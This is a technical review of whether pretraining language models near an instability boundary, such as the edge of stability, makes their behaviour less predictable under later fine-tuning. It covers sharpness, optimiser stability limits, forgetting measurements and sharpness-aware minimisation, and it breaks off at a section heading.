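# Does training near an instability boundary make a model less predictable under later fine-tuning?

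## What an instability boundary is, and what it means for fine-tuning to be predictable

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as worked mathematics problems or conversations in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for one openly released family of models. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected data ("midtraining") and on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend them to long documents. They then went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers,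 and reinforcement learning.

A regime boundary is a value of a training setting at which the course or result of training changes abruptly. The best understood is the learning rate above which training steps become unstable. Other boundaries involve loss spikes, which are sudden and usually temporary jumps in the model's error, or a critical data fraction, which is the share of one kind of training data at which the model's behaviour switches. The hypothesis is that a model trained close to such a boundary changes more, or more erratically, when someone later fine-tunes it a little.

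Much of a model's safety behaviour comes from fine-tuning, and customers often fine-tune the model again. If training near an instability boundary made the model respond erratically to later fine-tuning, a safety test run before the customer's fine-tuning would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour afterwards, and developers would have a reason to stay further from the boundary. But staying further away can hurt performance. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) remarks in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* that the best-performing settings typically lie near the edge of instability. No published experiment appears to test the whole hypothesis by measuring, across several boundaries, how closeness affects the size and spread of the later change, so the evidence comes from studies that each test part of it.

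### Loss, learning rate and sharpness

A model is a long list of numbers called weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss rises by 0.1, the geometric average of p has fallen by roughly 10 per cent. The loss forms a landscape over all possible weights, and training moves downhill on it. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and shifts the weights the opposite way. The learning rate, η, controls how far the weights move.

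The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the greatest curvature in any direction.

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In a valley with curvature h, the loss at distance x from the bottom is ½hx² above its minimum, and the gradient is hx, so one step takes x to (1 − ηh)x. With a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is a curvature of 2,000. At a curvature of 1,000, the multiplier 1 − ηh is 0, and a single step reaches the bottom. At 1,900 it is −0.9, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends a tenth closer to it. At 2,000 it is −1, and the weights jump back and forth forever without getting closer. At 2,100 it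 is −1.1, and after fifty steps the weights are more than a hundred times as far from the bottom as when they started.

Real networks often survive crossing the boundary because their loss landscape is not an exact bowl. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can jump out of the valley and settle somewhere flatter. It also describes how, under a constant learning rate, the sharpness climbs until it hovers around the boundary, a state called the edge of stability. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step using past gradients, so its boundary applies to curvature rescaled in the same way.

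### The physical analogy and its weak points

The intuition behind the hypothesis comes from physics. As an iron magnet warms towards the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, its response to a weak outside field becomes very large. Ecologists and climate scientists look for related signs before a collapse, and the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* lists rising variance and slowing recovery among them. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* sets out the standard mathematics. If a system returns to equilibrium at rate α while noise of strength σ disturbs it, its variance settles at σ²/2α. The variance therefore doubles when the return rate halves, and grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

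The analogy holds for gradient descent while a training run is in progress. Suppose the random choice of training examples adds noise of variance s² to x at every step. The long-run variance of x is then s²/(1 − (1 − ηh)²), which equals s² when ηh = 1, about 5s² when ηh = 1.9, and about 50s² when ηh = 1.99.

Sohl-Dickstein's experiments show something similar for training settings. He trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, mostly for 500 steps, over a fine grid of two learning rates, one for each layer. The initial weights and data stayed the same. The boundary between runs that converged and runs that diverged was a fractal, with new detail at every magnification over more than ten powers of ten. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks for such boundaries in the kind of transformer that underlies most language models, reports that the fractal dimensions in the earlier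 work ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve would have dimension 1, and a shape that fills the plane would have dimension 2. Near such a boundary, a tiny change in learning rate can determine whether a run converges. The experiments therefore link being near the boundary to unpredictability within the same training run, but they did not test later fine-tuning.

The main reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the boundary applies to a training process, with a particular learning rate and particular data, while fine-tuning acts on the finished weights, usually with different steps and different data. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the learning rate for a one-billion-parameter model peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining, and was 4 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ in reinforcement learning. Suppose the optimiser is plain gradient descent and ηh was 1.9 at the pretraining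 peak. At a tenth of that learning rate, with h unchanged, ηh is 0.19 and the multiplier is 0.81, so the steps no longer overshoot.

Learning-rate schedules complicate this. In that recipe, the pretraining rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end, which is exactly the rate used for supervised fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues observe that sharpness tends to rise as the rate falls, so the finished weights could be about as close to the limit for fine-tuning as they were to the limit for the last steps of pretraining. Other recipes lower the rate further. In the settings for OLMo 2 1B in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the learning rate falls from 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ to zero in midtraining, then is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for preference tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning. At a learning rate of zero, the limit 2/η is infinite, so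 no model is near it. "Trained close to a boundary" therefore has to describe the history of a run, most naturally its peak learning rate.

The fine-tuning data matter as much as the step size, because how close a model is to the instability boundary depends partly on what it is trained on next. Kalra and colleagues define "relative critical sharpness" as 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which one step along an update computed on the fine-tuning data raises the pretraining loss. They measured it on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, using the same weights for every data mix. When the new data were mostly mathematics, the value for general web text was ten times that for the other tasks they checked, and it fell as they mixed web text back in.

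Some of the sensitivity may not carry over to fine-tuning. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* that two saved copies of a model with identical weights can take different next steps if those averages differ. In their experiments, small changes to the averages disturbed continued training about as much as small changes to the weights. Fine-tuning commonly starts with these averages at zero, which would remove any sensitivity stored in them.

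In physics, true critical behaviour requires an infinitely large system. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes networks trained on percolation patterns, which are random grids where a large-scale connected cluster appears once the share of open sites passes about 0.593. The networks' susceptibilities, which measure their response to slight shifts in the data, showed no unusual change near that value. This is weak evidence against the analogy with physics, because the grids were small, the experiments had another purpose, and the transition was in the data. Abrupt changes also do not always come with warning signs. The work on financial meltdowns, for example, found no critical slowing down beforehand.

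### Three meanings of "less predictable"

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model ten times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Before fine-tuning, the model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests. If all ten copies end at 60 per cent, the average shift is large, but one trial run would have revealed it. If the copies end anywhere between 40 and 90 per cent, the spread is wide, and one trial run would be misleading. A third question is whether the developer could have predicted the 60 per cent from any measurement of the base model. A model can be unpredictable in any one of these three senses without the other two.

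How much fine-tuned models differ from one another depends on which random choice varies. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each, and gave each model the same safety training under two further seeds, producing 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get round the refusal. When two copies of one base model differed only in the order of the safety data, their failure rates correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 with a different pretraining seed, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the dataset differed too. Randomness in the safety training therefore added little spread, but a forecast based on the recipe alone would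 still miss a good deal. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67 per cent of comparisons across safety-training seeds, but in only 27 per cent across pretraining seeds. None of these models had a known distance from any instability boundary, so the figures are a baseline for ordinary spread. They also show that comparing one base model on each side of a boundary cannot separate the effect of the boundary from that of the pretraining seed.

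A model's response to further training can vary little between repeats and still be hard to predict. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97 and disturbed it at saved points by tripling the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps. Repeats from the same point agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.934 after 500 steps. Fifteen descriptors of the network's interior carried information about the response within a single run. When Truong used them to identify points from separately trained runs that would respond alike, they beat weight norm and loss by 16.1 per cent, but 30 per cent of placebo versions did as well or better. This is a clear example, though it comes from a tiny network and a single kind of disturbance.

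A language model's current performance can be a poor guide to how it will respond to further training. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, fine-tuned 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and tested whether they could predict which of each pair would do better afterwards. Choosing the variant with the lower perplexity, a direct transform of the loss, was wrong more than 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Part of that error probably comes from the study's design, because several variants had trained on objectives other than next-token prediction, which makes a next-token measure less informative. But a classifier trained on five indicators was still wrong for about a quarter of pairs. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a case with three training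 stages, in which models with nearly equal loss on the second stage's data differed clearly on that same data after the third.

### Measures of shift and spread

The most common measure of the average shift is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour through later training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the rise in pretraining loss, which is the fine-tuned model's loss on held-out pretraining text minus the base model's loss on the same text. The paper compares models at equal loss on the fine-tuning data, because a model that has barely learned the new task will also have forgotten little.

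Average loss can stay the same while individual predictions change. Top-1 disagreement is the share of positions at which two models rank different tokens first. It measures shift between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and spread between two fine-tuned siblings. In a small example from Liu and colleagues, slightly perturbing the weights and then training further changed 28 of 200 answers on a benchmark with two possible answers per question. Accuracy stayed at 56.0 per cent, so 14 answers went from wrong to right and 14 went from right to wrong.

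Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation over seeds, which is the typical distance of a run's result from the average of all the runs. Estimating it well takes more runs than most studies can do. With five runs on each side of a boundary, a standard one-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects a difference only if the variance on one side is more than six times that on the other. An observed doubling of the standard deviation, which is four times the variance, would not pass that test with five runs on each side, but it would with ten. A study that finds no extra spread with three seeds is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

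The loss barrier compares two sets of weights directly. Draw a straight line between them, measure the loss along it, and subtract at each point the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over a between 0 and 1 of [ L(aθ + (1 − a)θ′) − aL(θ) − (1 − a)L(θ′) ]

A barrier near zero means that both sets of weights lie in the same low-loss region. A high barrier means that the runs ended in different regions, even if they score equally well. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copy a network, perturb one copy, train both on identical batches, and then measure the barrier between them. In some of their language-model experiments, longer pretraining led to higher barriers after fine-tuning. This links the spread between fine-tuned models to the state of the base model, though not to any instability boundary. They also found little or no correlation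 between the barrier and the distance between the weights in fine-tuned language models, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

### The quadratic estimate

How much forgetting should a given fine-tuning update cause? Write θ for the base model's weights, Δ for the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L for the pretraining loss. For a small Δ, a Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

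where g is the gradient of the pretraining loss at θ and H its Hessian. After long pretraining g should be small. Watts and colleagues drop that term and write what remains as a product:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature along Δ)

An update of length 0.01 along the sharpest direction has a squared length of 0.0001. It raises the pretraining loss by ½ × 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.1 if the curvature in that direction is 2,000, and by 0.033 if the curvature is 667. An update of the same length that points elsewhere raises the loss less. If only a tenth of its squared length lies along the direction with curvature 2,000 and the rest lies in flat directions, the loss rises by 0.01.

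Under plain gradient descent, the stability limits on sharpness are 2,000 and 667 for learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003. If training holds the sharpness near its limit, the run with the higher learning rate, which is closer to diverging, ends at a flatter point and forgets a third as much under the same update. For this boundary, the estimate gives the opposite result from the physical analogy, at least for the average shift.

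Higher curvature can also widen the spread between seeds. Suppose two seeds produce updates of length 0.010 and 0.011, both along the sharpest direction. With curvature 2,000, the loss rises by 0.100 and 0.121, a gap of 0.021. With curvature 667, the gap is 0.007. The gap shrinks in proportion to the shift, so the ratio between the two runs stays the same. A wider standard deviation in a model that also forgets more may therefore reflect only higher curvature, so it helps to report spread relative to shift as well as absolute spread.

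The estimate fails when the update is large or when some gradient remains. A large update takes the weights outside the region where a quadratic describes the loss. Watts and colleagues tested the formula on small models and found that it usually gives too high an estimate there. Behaviour can also stop tracking the loss, since refusals may hold steady and then collapse once the weights leave the safety basin, the region around a safety-trained model in which its safe behaviour persists. A remaining gradient adds a term that the estimate neglects. This term grows in proportion to the length of the update, while the quadratic term grows with its square, so the gradient matters most when the update is short. With a slope of 1 along the update and curvature 2,000, the neglected term is a tenth of the quadratic one at length 0.01 and equal to it at length 0.001. If the neglected term is negative,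 a little fine-tuning lowers the pretraining loss.

Sharpness also depends on how a network's weights represent its function. Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by ab, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function and zero loss, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Raw sharpness is therefore a poor basis for comparing models with different architectures or differently scaled weights. It is safer to compare the curvature along the fine-tuning update together with the update's length, although these describe the base model and the fine-tuning run as a pair.

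## Language-model pretraining at the edge of stability

Several groups have measured how close language models come to the learning-rate limit. Most of the models they tested spent much of pretraining at or near it.

### Why training diverges above the limit

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature in that direction. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and there are two directions, with curvatures 2,100 and 10. Each step then multiplies the displacement by −1.1 in the steep direction and by 0.99 in the flat one. The weights slowly approach the minimum along the flat direction but overshoot it by more each step along the steep one, which soon accounts for nearly all of the loss.

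The largest eigenvalue therefore sets the limit for the whole network. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) state in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that, for a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges from every starting point if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness, and diverges from almost every starting point if it is above. The exceptions are points with no displacement from the minimum along the directions whose curvature is too high for that learning rate.

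### Why sharpness climbs to the limit and stays there

Sharpness usually falls early in training and then rises until it reaches the limit. Researchers call this rise progressive sharpening. The model with two weights and loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how fitting the data can increase curvature. If training starts at a = b = 0.1, gradient descent increases both weights equally. Sharpness falls from 0.99 to 0.5, then climbs to 2 at the minimum, where a = b = 1. A small change in a changes the output, ab, by b times as much, so the output becomes more sensitive to each weight as both grow.

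Classifiers have another source of sharpening. The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the model's output is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it is greatest at p = 1/2. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that training a toy network can move some examples towards p = 1/2, which takes the sharpness past 2/η.

More generally, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that sharpness rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that this rise, called progressive sharpening, is stronger with more data, deeper networks and larger batches. The learning rate determines how far sharpness can rise. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening did not appear when the learning rate was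 high enough to hold the sharpness below its initial value.

In a real network the curvature varies, which can bring a run back after it crosses the stability limit. Write the loss near a valley floor as F(y) + ½S(y)x², where y is the position along the valley, x is the displacement across it and S is the sharpness. The slope along the valley is then F′(y) + ½S′(y)x². While x is tiny, the second term is negligible, and training moves along the valley towards lower loss and, often, higher sharpness. Once S passes the limit of 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. The second term grows with x² and pushes y towards lower sharpness. When S drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and sharpening resumes. This cycle, called self-stabilisation, keeps the sharpness near the limit. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair et al., 2026) lists it among several proposed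 mechanisms and traces it to the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

A catapult is a larger, one-off version of the same escape. Take the two-weight model near a = 10, b = 0.1, where the sharpness is about 100, and train with a learning rate of 0.021, which is stable only for sharpness below about 95. The error ab − 1 changes sign at every step and initially grows by about 10 per cent each time. Each step also multiplies a² − b², the imbalance between the weights, by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², where η is the learning rate. The imbalance shrinks by less than a thousandth of one per cent per step when the error is 0.1, but by 0.4 per cent when the error is 3. Minima with less imbalance are flatter, so the loss climbs until the weights have moved far enough for the sharpness to fall below 95. The error then shrinks to zero, and the run ends at a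 flatter minimum, again with zero loss.

### The limit for Adam

For Adam with weight decay, Kalra and colleagues derive the limit

preconditioned sharpness = (2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of the weight decay and β₁ sets how much of the previous average gradient Adam keeps at each step. "Preconditioned" means that the curvature is rescaled in the same way as Adam's steps.

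The momentum factor affects the curvature limit far more than weight decay does. At the limit, the gradient along the sharpest direction alternates between +g and −g at every step. Adam's averaging cancels most of it, leaving a gradient of size g(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). With the common value β₁ = 0.9, that is g/19, so the limit is 19 times higher than it would be without momentum. At a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, the limit is 19 × (5,000 − 0.1), or roughly 95,000. Removing weight decay would raise it by only about 2.

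### Measurements on language models

Two features of language-model training make the edge hard to detect. Mini-batches (the small random samples of data used for each step) add noise, which can shift the stability limit. The Hessian also has some negative eigenvalues. Along a direction with curvature −c, each step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc, so gradient descent on a quadratic approximation of the loss diverges at any learning rate, even when the real run is stable.

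Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by simulation in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At each saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and added enough curvature to offset the negative part. They then trained on this approximation for 25 or 50 steps, using mini-batches and a range of learning rates. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge if the lowest learning rate that caused an explosion was within 10 per cent of the rate in use at that checkpoint.

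They tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. The edge was common, and in one example the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate used in training but diverged at 1.2 times. The edge disappeared when the learning rate had fallen far enough or when batches were small. In their smallest model, with batches below a certain size, simulations after the early phase of training stayed bounded at every learning rate they tried.

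Meterez and colleagues dispute the small-batch result. They point out that 50 steps with small batches cover too few tokens for a slow instability to show. They trained a 150-million-parameter model with batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, and ran their own quadratic simulations for up to a tenth of the training budget, varying the batch size as well as the learning rate. Halving the learning rate always made the simulation stable, so every model was at most a factor of two beyond the boundary. The boundary was a fixed learning rate for large batches, but for small batches it depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which suggests that noise was causing the instability. The longer test is more convincing for small batches, although it covers only one model size. They also had to remove the most extreme 1 per cent of sequences, many of them connected to rare tokens, because otherwise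 nearly every setting diverged after a single spike.

Instability caused by noise can be hard to see in a handful of runs. In an example from the same paper, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by either 0 or −2, with equal probability. After ten steps, 1,023 of every 1,024 runs are expected to be exactly at the minimum, and the other is 1,024 times as far away as it started. The average squared distance doubles with every step even though almost every run converges. The example concerns spread across the original training runs, not across later fine-tuning runs.

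Evidence from larger models is less direct. Kalra and colleagues measured the preconditioned sharpness of models with about 100 million parameters. It fell as the learning rate rose during the initial warm-up, stayed at the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, they used critical sharpness, which takes less computation to measure. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which one step along the current update raises the loss, and finding it takes five or six loss evaluations. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector, so it cannot exceed the sharpness.

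The critical sharpness of OLMo-2 dropped early, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and midtraining on another 50 billion. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at 7 billion parameters. It does not show that the model was at the edge of stability, because the measurements used batches about 60 times smaller than those in training and relied on rebuilt versions of Adam's running averages.

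### What changes with Muon

Muon, an optimiser increasingly used for pretraining, makes the boundary harder to define. It replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all roughly equal, so the update is about equally strong in every direction the gradient covers. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) generalised sharpness to a family of methods that includes a close relative of Muon. In the paper's neural-network experiments, the generalised sharpness also rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η.

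In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this quantity approached 2/η in language models with 130 million parameters too, but the side-to-side motion was almost absent. In a one-dimensional valley exactly at the limit, each gradient descent step reverses the previous one, so the cosine between successive updates is −1. In four runs of Muon without momentum, the median cosine was between −0.048 and −0.032, so successive updates were nearly at right angles. In a run with momentum, the median was 0.712.

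Exceeding the limit also has less predictable consequences for such methods. Zaika and Shumaylov constructed a two-dimensional quadratic in which one set of starting directions becomes unstable at a step size of 4/3 and another only at 2. Between these values, about a third of starting directions still lead to convergence. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues trained a small image classifier with Muon and found that it ran above the limit expected for Adam-type methods without diverging. They leave open where Muon's actual boundary lies. When Chen and colleagues doubled Muon's learning rate partway through training, the loss rose at first but finished lower than in the run with an unchanged rate.

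Distances from the edge measured under Adam and under Muon therefore cannot be compared directly. If a developer pretrains with Muon and fine-tunes with Adam, fine-tuning has a different stability boundary from pretraining.

### Being at the edge does not identify a fragile model

If most ordinary runs with Adam spend much of their time at this boundary, being there is not enough to distinguish fragile models from robust ones. Training can also go well past the boundary. Cai and colleagues estimated that, at a peak learning rate of 0.04, the stability limit was on average only a tenth of the rate in use. But these runs ended with a higher loss, so a developer tuning for performance would avoid them.

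Two models equally close to their own stability limits can also respond differently to fine-tuning. The one trained at the higher learning rate is flatter, so by the quadratic estimate it should forget less.

The measurements so far show only that language models are pretrained near the edge of stability. They don't show how much a model will change under later fine-tuning or how much those changes will vary. Both depend on the model's sharpness at the end of pretraining and on the stability limit during fine-tuning.

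### Fine-tuning sets a new limit

Suppose plain gradient descent trains a model at learning rate r until its sharpness reaches the stability limit of 2/r. The learning rate then decays to 0.1r, which raises the limit to 20/r, and progressive sharpening can resume. If sharpness reaches 20/r, pretraining ends at the edge of stability. Fine-tuning at 0.5r would then lower the limit to 4/r, so the model would start fine-tuning with sharpness five times the limit.

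The table gives the factor by which one fine-tuning step multiplies a displacement along the sharpest direction. Training is unstable if the factor is below −1.

| Fine-tuning rate | Limit on sharpness | Factor if sharpness is still 2/r | Factor if sharpness has risen to 20/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | 4/r | 0 | −9 |
| 0.1r | 20/r | 0.8 | −1 |
| 0.05r | 40/r | 0.9 | 0 |

The value 20/r is an upper bound, and real models may stay well below it. Meterez and colleagues saw curvature grow again as the learning rate decayed. But when Cai and colleagues cut the rate sharply, the estimated limit stayed well above the new rate for the rest of the run they observed, so the model never returned to the edge. The recipe mentioned earlier, in which supervised fine-tuning used a tenth of the peak pretraining rate, corresponds to the middle row. Fine-tuning would start at the limit only if curvature had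 risen as far as it could.

An unstable start would probably cause a catapult rather than ruin the model. The loss would rise, the weights would move to a flatter region, and fine-tuning would continue from there. That could produce a large average shift from very little data. It could also widen the spread between runs, because a factor of −9 amplifies small differences along the sharpest direction as well as the displacement itself. Both predictions come from the arithmetic, and none of these studies tested them by fine-tuning the same model on either side of the new limit. Warm-up should soften the effect, since a gradually rising learning rate gives the sharpness time to fall.

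The arithmetic also depends on the relevant sharpness staying the same after the switch, but new data and a restarted Adam can both change it. A fine-tuning run can be stable on its own loss and still damage what the model learned in pretraining.

### Staying in the pretraining basin

Relative critical sharpness is relevant to that last possibility. It is high when even a small fine-tuning step raises the pretraining loss. According to Kalra and colleagues, a model stays in its pretraining basin, the region of weights where the pretraining loss remains low, if the fine-tuning learning rate is below 2 divided by this quantity.

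Kalra and colleagues also took the measurement for OLMo-2 7B with the loss on other tasks in place of the pretraining loss. Adding web text to a mix of mostly mathematics allowed the model to take larger steps without raising the loss on any of the tasks, but only until web text made up about 70 per cent of the mix. As the share approached 100 per cent, the values for mathematics and general-knowledge questions rose, and these tasks, rather than the pretraining loss, began to limit the usable learning rate.

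Kalra and colleagues then trained the model for 16,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, at different learning rates and with different proportions of web text. They tested it on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GSM8K scores improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model out of its pretraining basin. MMLU scores held up best when the model stayed in that basin. Mixing in pretraining data therefore protected general performance but somewhat reduced the gain in mathematics. The best compromise was about 60 per cent web text with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 70 per cent suggested by single-step measurements.

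This experiment links a stability threshold to the size of later changes in a model of realistic scale. However, the threshold depended on the fine-tuning data and learning rate. All the runs also began from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the results cannot show whether pretraining closer to or further from the edge would have changed how fragile the model was. They do show that a developer can change how much a given pretrained model forgets by choosing the fine-tuning data mix and learning rate.

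## Higher peak learning rates and sharpness-aware training

Kalra and colleagues varied the fine-tuning of a single base model. Watts and colleagues instead pretrained many base models with different settings and fine-tuned all of them in the same ways. Models pretrained at higher learning rates, and so closer to divergence, forgot less.

### The learning-forgetting trade-off

The study covers more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The base models follow the OLMo design, have 20, 60 or 150 million parameters, and were trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. The standard optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 10 million tokens from each of five datasets: StarCoder (code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (following instructions) and MusicPile (music).

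Watts and colleagues compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. They fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², and measured each fine-tuned model's loss on the new data and on held-out pretraining text. A base model's learning-forgetting frontier consists of the results that no other run from the same base model beats on both losses. One base model has a better frontier than another if its fine-tuned models have lower pretraining loss at the same fine-tuning loss.

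The frontier uses the final pretraining loss rather than the rise in that loss. A poorly trained base model has less performance to lose, so its loss could rise only slightly and still end up higher than a better model's. By this measure, a model that starts with a higher loss counts as better only if its rise is smaller by more than the initial gap.

### Less forgetting at every higher peak rate

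Watts and colleagues pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens at five peak learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³. A peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave the lowest pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on StarCoder, however, the frontier improved with every increase in the peak rate, up to the highest, which was ten times the best rate for the base model. The rates ranked in the same order whether the learning rate fell gradually throughout pretraining or stayed constant until a final decay.

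The learning-rate sweep by Watts and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether pretraining near the learning-rate limit makes later fine-tuning more damaging. The average shift was smaller in runs closer to the limit, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the runs can only be ranked by closeness, because Watts and colleagues did not measure each run's distance from the stability limit, and even their highest rate produced a usable model.

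The benefit of raising the learning rate probably stops at some point. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) studies merging, which averages the weights of two trained networks and works only if the averaged network also has a low loss. Networks trained at higher learning rates gained more accuracy from merging, even compared with networks that were equally accurate beforehand, but merging failed when the rate was too high. Merging differs from fine-tuning, but this result is a reason not to assume the trend continues all the way to the instability boundary.

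### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness is what reduces forgetting, a training method that aims for flatness should reduce it too. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to make image classifiers more accurate on new images. Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights θ. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

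minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each step computes the gradient g at the current weights θ and moves uphill by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. It computes a second gradient there, then returns to θ and uses that gradient for the downhill step. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Watts and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 and passed the second gradient to AdamW.

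Self-stabilisation helps to explain why SAM lowers sharpness. Displacement across a valley pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but at the edge of stability the displacement only becomes large enough to matter once sharpness has passed its limit. If SAM's uphill move points mostly across the valley, it creates a displacement of roughly ρ, and therefore a push towards flatter regions, at every step. Watts and colleagues expected SAM with small batches to reduce the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) more than the largest eigenvalue alone.

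For a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. These increases lower the geometric average probability of the correct token by about 39 and 10 per cent respectively. SAM reused the learning rate that worked best for AdamW, so it had no tuning advantage. It gave better trade-offs between pretraining and fine-tuning loss on all five datasets. The gains were largest on StarCoder and MusicPile and smallest on Tülu-3, perhaps because it is the most similar to the pretraining text.

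Watts and colleagues compared SAM and AdamW base models with equal pretraining loss and found that the SAM models still forgot less. This suggests that SAM does more than slow learning, which stopping AdamW early would also do. The gap in forgetting widened as pretraining grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens. On some datasets, pretraining AdamW models beyond some point made them worse after fine-tuning, an effect called catastrophic overtraining. SAM models did not show this effect at the budgets tested.

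### Shorter annealing

Because sharpness can grow again as the learning rate falls, Watts and colleagues also varied the length of the final decay in 60-million-parameter models, always ending at a tenth of the peak rate. The base model had its lowest loss when the decay took up the last 20 per cent of training, but the best frontier on StarCoder came from a decay of 5 per cent, the shortest they tried.

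They also used SAM only during the decay, with AdamW before that. If the decay takes up 10 per cent of training, this adds about 10 per cent to the computation, compared with about 100 per cent for SAM throughout. It kept much of the benefit, which suggests that the last part of pretraining strongly affects how fragile the finished model is.

### Rounding the weights and adding noise

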